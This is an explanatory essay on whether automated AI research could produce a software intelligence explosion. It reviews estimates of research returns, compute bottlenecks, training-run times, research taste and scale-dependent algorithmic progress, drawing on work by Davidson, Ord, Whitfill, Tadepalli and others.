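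In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour, since it produces ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as a lower bound, because laboratories could also make the researchers smarter. But he adds that even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI good at tasks whose results no computer can score.

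### From 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson tried to correct for some of these problems. They first raised their estimate of r to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that training efficiency doesn't measure. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be increasing. Davidson and Tom Houlden made the corrections one by one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

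They began with an r of 1.4, the median for computer vision. Better training makes a model more capable and also reduces the compute it needs, and they judged that doubling training efficiency had about the same effect as doubling the number of researchers twice. This raised r to 2.8. Improvements made after the main training stage, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, raised it to about 4.

The remaining corrections all lowered r. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers couldn't keep running more experiments, which brought r down to about 3. They also couldn't make the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden used an older OpenAI estimate, based on the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. That estimate had efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every nine, so they multiplied r by 9/16 and got 1.7.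 Finally, they expected returns to worsen as software improved between then and 2030, which lowered their median estimate to 1.2.

Some of these steps rest on evidence, but their sizes are mostly matters of judgement. The upward corrections nearly triple r and the downward ones cut it by 70%, so modest changes to either would move the median across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, but this number follows from the range they chose. If the probability is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, 58% of it lies above the threshold of 1.

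### Simulating the explosion

Their simulation begins when a laboratory first deploys AI that can do all of its research. They assumed that 30 AIs would replace each human researcher, and that every AI would be as able as that person and think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but software would improve much less than 900 times as fast, partly because the AIs would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

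Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, the researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If half of recent progress came from software, that average implies that software progress would become 10 times faster. The researchers' answers about separate sources of improvement implied 28 times faster, and a simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

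From there the simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. After each doubling, it multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p·(1/r − 1)),

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median for p is 0.3, lower than most values of λ because it also allows for limited experiments. The simulation then subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further.

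They ran it many times with random values from each range and obtained these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means a year of combined gains from compute and software at recent rates. Because software supplied half of those gains, three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. For comparison, GPT-2 came out about three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out another two or three years before o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

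The first row depends more on the initial jump than on acceleration. If software improved at a constant eight times the old pace for a year, it would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only 3% less time than the last. Since r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible improvement. The typical result is a large step up in speed, followed by a mild acceleration and then a slowdown. Compressing ten years into one usually requires a high r, a large initial jump and a distant limit all at once.

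Davidson and Houlden described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. A commenter on the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* still worried that readers would mistake its formality for evidence. The concern is fair, because running a simulation thousands of times doesn't make its inputs less speculative. The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter, and it shows that a year of fairly dramatic progress doesn't require a high r.

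The simulation assumes that research switches from human to fully automated in a single step, which already looks unrealistic. Earlier AI will have found many of the easy improvements before research is fully automated. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies, according to Chan and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version with a gradual transition, and their broad conclusions stayed the same.

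### How far software could improve

Software can't keep improving forever on fixed chips, since no algorithm will let a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how far away the limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimated that a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP over the years in which a person learns. They supposed that a future model comparable to a human expert would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would make training 100,000 times more efficient.

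Davidson and Houlden thought software could go well beyond the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to their work, and often learn it from poor material. They also seem to have too little experience for the size of their brains. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and gets roughly 10⁹ moments of experience in 30 years, counting one per second. If the Chinchilla rule applied to brains, they would need 20 moments for every connection, about two million times as many as they get. Brains also face physical constraints that software doesn't, such as slow signals and learning rules that can use only local information.

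Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed that these advantages were worth another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹². Their total range was 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³. Davidson and Houlden used a somewhat lower range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, partly because they suspected some of the gains overlapped.

These are the weakest numbers in the argument, because a connection in the brain may not be equivalent to a parameter and nobody knows how many training examples a second of human life contains. The 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues reported for GPT-2 is large by historical standards, but it covers less than three of the thirteen factors of ten. The first part of the gap also depends on how much compute it takes to train the first fully automated researcher. If a training run the size of Grok 4's were enough, software would be only about 500 times less efficient than the brain.

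Still, the limit would have to be quite close to prevent a large change. A factor of 10¹³ is 43 doublings. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software would complete them in about seven years, and by then each doubling would take nine days instead of six months. In practice, r would probably fall, as it does in the simulation, and progress would slow before software reached the limit.

### Waiting for training runs

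The calculations so far leave out the time needed to train each new model, which according to Chan and colleagues can be three months or more. If each generation of AI can design only a slightly better successor, training time could determine how fast AI improves.

Developers can improve an AI system without training a new model. They can fine-tune the existing model repeatedly or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. Ord doubts that such changes alone could sustain an explosion, because a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of useful changes.

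Eth and Davidson's other solution is to shorten training runs. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to finish in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. It would have good reason to do this, because when progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date before it is finished.

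Shortening training runs can take only a small share of software gains. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a laboratory that wants training runs to shrink in step with the doubling time has to devote a share s = (λ − β)/(1 + λ) of each doubling to speed. Here s is a sixteenth, which makes each run about 4% shorter than it would have been one doubling earlier. The rest of the gain goes into better researchers. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly, and the end point moves from 7.5 years to about 12. Because s is positive whenever r is above 1, shorter runs delay the explosion in this model without preventing it. Davidson and Houlden similarly found that adding retraining to their simulation left their broad forecast for the first year unchanged.

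Better software alone could sustain an explosion only as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it must fall towards zero fast enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If successive runs last 3 months, 3/2 months, 3/3 months, 3/4 months and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first run lasts 3 months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, an endless series of runs takes only 30 months.

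Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can approach zero, since some steps will always take a minimum amount of time. But growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a week and was 20% better than the last, software would improve about 13,000-fold in a year. If each took two months and doubled efficiency, it would improve 64-fold. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation times were falling, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stopped falling, and finally level off. To make this easier to track, he suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

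## Would scarce compute or human-only tasks stop it?

An automated laboratory would need chips for more than its final training runs. Researchers first test their ideas in many smaller runs, which use experimental compute. Training compute goes into the final run, and inference compute runs finished models, including any AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. Experiments are defined broadly here as any training that didn't directly shape a released model.

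Scarce compute is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They could waste less compute on each experiment, but once they had cut what waste they could, progress would slow because each improvement would take more experiments than the last. A laboratory might also run short of people if AI remains unable to do some research tasks.

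### How well labour can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs buses and drivers. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve.

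The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For research effort F, compute K and labour L, it is

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 it becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). Davidson's 2023 model used the same formula to combine human and AI tasks, and its ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of two thirds.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays fixed at 1, and AI raises labour from 1 to 100. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. At σ = 1 it rises to √100, or 10. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The same formula gives these multiples for other cases:

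| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 100-fold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r, the returns to software research, to exceed 1. At σ = 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling and r no longer decides the outcome. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

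### Estimates from other industries

At first nobody had an estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing, where economists had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a σ this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that scarce compute was the best objection to such an explosion, but that he didn't find it convincing.

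At σ = 0.7, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could improve software only five or six times as fast as today's staff do. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at anywhere from 2 to 100 times. Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible, because a laboratory with that much labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the failing ones early and optimise all its code, while a washing-machine factory has few opportunities of this kind.

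He also doubts that the borrowed estimates apply to such an extreme case. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers might be smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would become six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. That takes people years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

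These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson's own range for σ, 0.83 to 1, rests largely on his judgement of how fast research could go with unlimited labour. That speed is the point in dispute, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on it.

Within his range, the choice of σ matters most in the later stages. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 10-fold at σ = 0.833 and 32-fold at σ = 1, while a 100,000-fold increase raises it 20-fold and 316-fold. Davidson therefore thinks compute is unlikely to block an explosion at the start but could well do so later. He tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

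### What the laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes.

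They then repeated the calculation, assuming instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

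A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company starts using 100 times as much compute per researcher. The price of compute has fallen 10-fold and the quantity has risen 100-fold, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size needs 1,000 times as much compute and costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run a tenth as many. The price of an experiment has risen 100-fold and the number per researcher has fallen 10-fold, so σ is 0.5.

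The data are too weak to show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the other estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the compute, although the two may define research differently.

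The first estimate is less secure than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

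### Small experiments and large ones

The two calculations give different answers because one assumes that only large experiments count. Davidson had already discussed this assumption in the Forethought note. When training becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability. Better software can therefore increase both inputs to research, because experiments and AI researchers both take less compute to run.

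In the CES formula, doubling both K and L doubles F, whatever the value of σ. So if the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, scarce compute no longer prevents an explosion, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

A sceptic can answer that the laboratory's best models would be improving too. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory could run 100 times as many experiments on models of today's ability. But if it also uses the gain to train a much better model, each of those experiments is only a hundredth as large relative to that model. If researchers learn only from experiments near the scale of their best model, they can run no more useful experiments than before, as in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation.

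Davidson thinks researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. This worked for Chinchilla, whose designers chose its size after studying hundreds of smaller runs. He also points out that over the past decade training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a leading company that expanded its research budget as fast as its training runs could have kept running as many large experiments as before.

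He makes another argument that doesn't depend on the size of experiments. In a CES formula with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits research progress. But a laboratory may have several routes to better AI, such as improving its scaffolding or having AI generate training data, and it needs only one that uses little compute. With abundant labour, it would presumably shift its effort to that route. This seems right for the early stages, though nobody knows how much progress any one route could yield.

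Even a σ of 1 would be a serious obstacle if compute had a large weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about two thirds, their estimate of compute's share of research spending. The weight equals the spending share only if markets are competitive and companies divide their budgets well. At this weight, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort only 4.6-fold, and r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Equivalently, the threshold stays at 1 and every estimate of r is divided by three, which reduces their central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6.

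They also calculated r directly from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while training efficiency improved by about 1.1. Weighting the inputs by their shares of spending gives an r of about 0.95, or 0.3 after the division by three. Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller deduction for scarce experiments, from about 4 to 3, which is one reason they thought an explosion more likely.

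### Testing the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill called for experiments that would test this objection directly. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve. It could also check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Other experiments could measure how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better data, because an explosion might be less likely if most of the progress came from data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that few organisations can afford tests at the largest scale, and that the model used to interpret the results might still be flawed.

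Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

These answers would show how much each input matters today but very little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and a manager probably couldn't guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. The difference becomes obvious only when labour grows far more than compute, as in the hundredfold case. A company can't hire 100 times the staff for one team, but it could give that team 100 times the usual number of AI agents without changing its experimental compute.

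Until someone runs such a test, the objection remains plausible but unproven. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of these economists list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

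### Getting more from each experiment

If a laboratory can't run more experiments, its researchers may still be able to choose better ones. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters of the AI Futures Project treat this as the most likely source of a software explosion. They distinguish coding from research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Their model combines the two as

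research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput, the rate at which a laboratory completes experiments, is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of coding labour and experimental compute, with an elasticity σ of about 0.87 in the central case. Automated coding speeds up research at first, but its benefits shrink as the project runs short of compute. Taste multiplies throughput, so doubling taste doubles progress on the same chips.

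The model has three stages. First, AI becomes able to do all of a project's coding. Then its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point it can do all the research. Finally, it improves itself towards superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

On fixed chips, progress accelerates if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research effort as the one before. If a doubling also makes taste 50% better, the next one takes 93% as long (1.4/1.5), and progress accelerates. If taste improves by only 30%, the next doubling takes 8% longer and progress slows. The forecasters call the first case a "taste-only singularity" because it needs neither better coding nor more compute. It occurs in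 38% of simulations that use the settings preferred by one of them, Eli Lifland.

The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that stalls until the project gets more compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43% chance that fully automated coding leads to superintelligence within three years, but he raised his personal forecast to 60%. He did so partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and partly because, as Davidson pointed out, a laboratory with abundant labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

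The multiplication in the formula is the questionable step, because it implies that good enough taste can make up for any shortage of experiments. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, an AI that always picked the right one would be 20 times as productive. To do better, it would have to find ideas that led to larger improvements. Nobody has measured how much better an AI's judgement could be than the best human's. The forecasters say that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

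METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts large gains without assuming fully automated coding or superhuman taste. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Because the forecast assumes a growing supply of chips, it doesn't show that a software explosion could happen with a fixed supply.

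### Tasks that only people can do

Many calculations of a software explosion begin when AI can already do all the research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies the earlier period, when people still have to do some of the tasks. He objects that the standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

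Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks left to people would cap total output. In Davidson's 2023 model, the cap was 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks AI does. Tadepalli's best guess for σ, here the elasticity between tasks, is 0.61, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.6. Automating half the tasks then raises the cap 6-fold, and automating 90% about 370-fold. The cap rises quickly, but only while AI keeps taking over new tasks.

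A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some of the algorithms in a training process. Suppose two steps each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", since AI will probably help most where a computer can easily check the result.

An explosion needs both a growing share of automated tasks and growing output per unit of inference compute. Growing output per unit of compute works like a growing population of automated researchers. Without it, a laboratory whose AI can do more tasks has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

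Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, like r, that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI's output per unit of compute by the growth rate of the research workforce. These rates are about 0.92 and 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that AI completes half the time. He combines its growth with the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure it, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the 46% of the horizon's growth that he attributes to software, he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

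The capability estimate assumes that METR's test tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. If research contains more very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, but the return is still about 1.4 if the other inputs keep their best values. So the conclusion that capability is growing fast enough is fairly robust, though not certain.

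Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence.

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. He calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The four estimates of that rate he combined range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and the lowest counts only improvements that work equally well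 at every scale.

The model includes the inference compute that runs the AI researchers but leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas or train a successor. It also assumes that some tasks always need people, and it doesn't capture an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

Accounting for the missing experiments could easily change the result, because the return to efficiency, 1.07, is so close to 1. If it had to be divided by three, like Ho and Whitfill's estimates, it would fall to about 0.36, and fewer than one in forty of Tadepalli's simulations would still end in an intelligence explosion. If experiments instead got cheaper as fast as AI labour, the return would not need to be divided.

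## Do better algorithms pay off only at larger scale?

Some algorithms save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Most models of takeoff leave this out. They multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute and assume that each can grow without the other, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as 100 times the chips, even if a laboratory buys no more. If most progress has come from algorithms that save more at larger scale, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't count on progress continuing at the same pace.

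The lowest of the rates Tadepalli combined comes from experiments that retrained older network designs and is far below the usual estimate of about threefold a year.

### What compute leaves unexplained

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate how much extra compute should have improved models, and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

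Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token of text counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

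Between 2014 and 2023, this rate would give a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and warned that recent methods might do little for small models. They also tried formulas in which algorithms change how quickly the loss falls with compute, instead of saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some of these fitted almost as well, so they couldn't tell from the data which was right.

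Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. On average it rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute). The best models gained a further 0.297 a year that compute didn't explain, and getting that much from compute alone would take

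e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much.

The estimate depends heavily on the model family used, with a factor of 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that his best guess was a gain of about tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main stage of training. He gave an 80% chance that the gain was between twofold and fiftyfold. But he also took seriously an objection from Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. It also attributes much less improvement to extra data than controlled experiments do, so it may attribute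 too much to algorithms. Whitfill's first estimate was that the growth rate is about nine times too high, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 13%.

Ho had another reason to doubt that efficiency had improved tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different.

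### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The biggest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from a newer way of rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. A better rule for adjusting the parameters reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the learning rate schedule had almost no effect.

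These gains also overlapped. Undoing four of the changes together raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold expected from their separate effects. The small Transformer was just 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network standard in language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements that the experiments left out, including better data, still brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

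Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the reducible part of the loss by 19% for the Transformers but only 14% for the LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs about a 24-fold increase in compute to match the improvement a Transformer gets from a tenfold increase, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Transformers with and without the newer components improved at almost the same rate, so those components save a roughly constant share of compute at any scale.

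The next step was to extend these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers took as the compute frontier in 2023. The total gain there is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for the 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule, whose advantage over the older rule also grows with scale, accounts for the 3.7-fold gain. All the other changes counted add up to only a 2.6-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on compute make up 88% of the total.

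Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it may have grown only 20-fold in ten years, or 35% a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

A single discovery can therefore look like years of steady progress if compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, but their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% every year, even if nobody discovers anything new.

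### How strong is the evidence?

The largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they help to explain. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be from about 500 to 36,000. Across that range, most of the gain still depends on scale, so that conclusion is more certain than the estimate of the total. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

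It may even understate the role of scale, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts designs always save a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the savings were larger and grew with compute. One found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to scale. It estimates that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

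But the same paper finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability, so some evidently know how to get much more from the same chips. Ho points to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on exam questions. From this he calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year at a fixed scale. So models can improve a great deal without more training compute, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from better data.

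### Algorithms that wait for chips

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what scale dependence could mean for an intelligence explosion. In both, C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

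| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute (T) fixed at 10, raising the quality of the algorithms (A) from 10 to 1,000 makes the AI a hundred times more capable under the first formula and no more capable under the second. Under the second formula, the better algorithms would help only once more chips were available, so a software explosion would stop as soon as A exceeded T.

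The second formula also shows that the usual method, dividing capability by compute, can credit research with gains that came from more compute. Suppose researchers already have algorithms of quality 1,000 and do no further work while compute grows from 10 to 1,000. Measured efficiency would rise from 10 to 1,000 even though the algorithms hadn't changed. Crediting that rise to research would inflate estimates of r, the returns to software research.

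The real world lies between the two formulas. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months in runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP and about every 7 months when compute was growing. Even the slower rate came mostly from the switch to Transformers. If r were overstated in the same proportion, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to about 0.65 to 1.0.

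Ho also notes that if software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, r roughly doubles, since ln 10 is about twice ln 3. Weighing this against the earlier correction, he came to think a software explosion was less likely than he had before, but still possible. He gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain within a year, which is inside Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

### Would a fixed stock of chips redirect the search?

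Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the evidence, that researchers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because compute was growing. Researchers expected much larger training runs, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might search for different algorithms, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change.

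This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the past to a world with a fixed stock of chips, but it doesn't show that there are algorithms that pay off without larger scale. University researchers had strong reason to look for such algorithms in the 2010s, but progress at small scale was modest. However, there were far fewer university researchers than the automated researchers a laboratory could run during an intelligence explosion.

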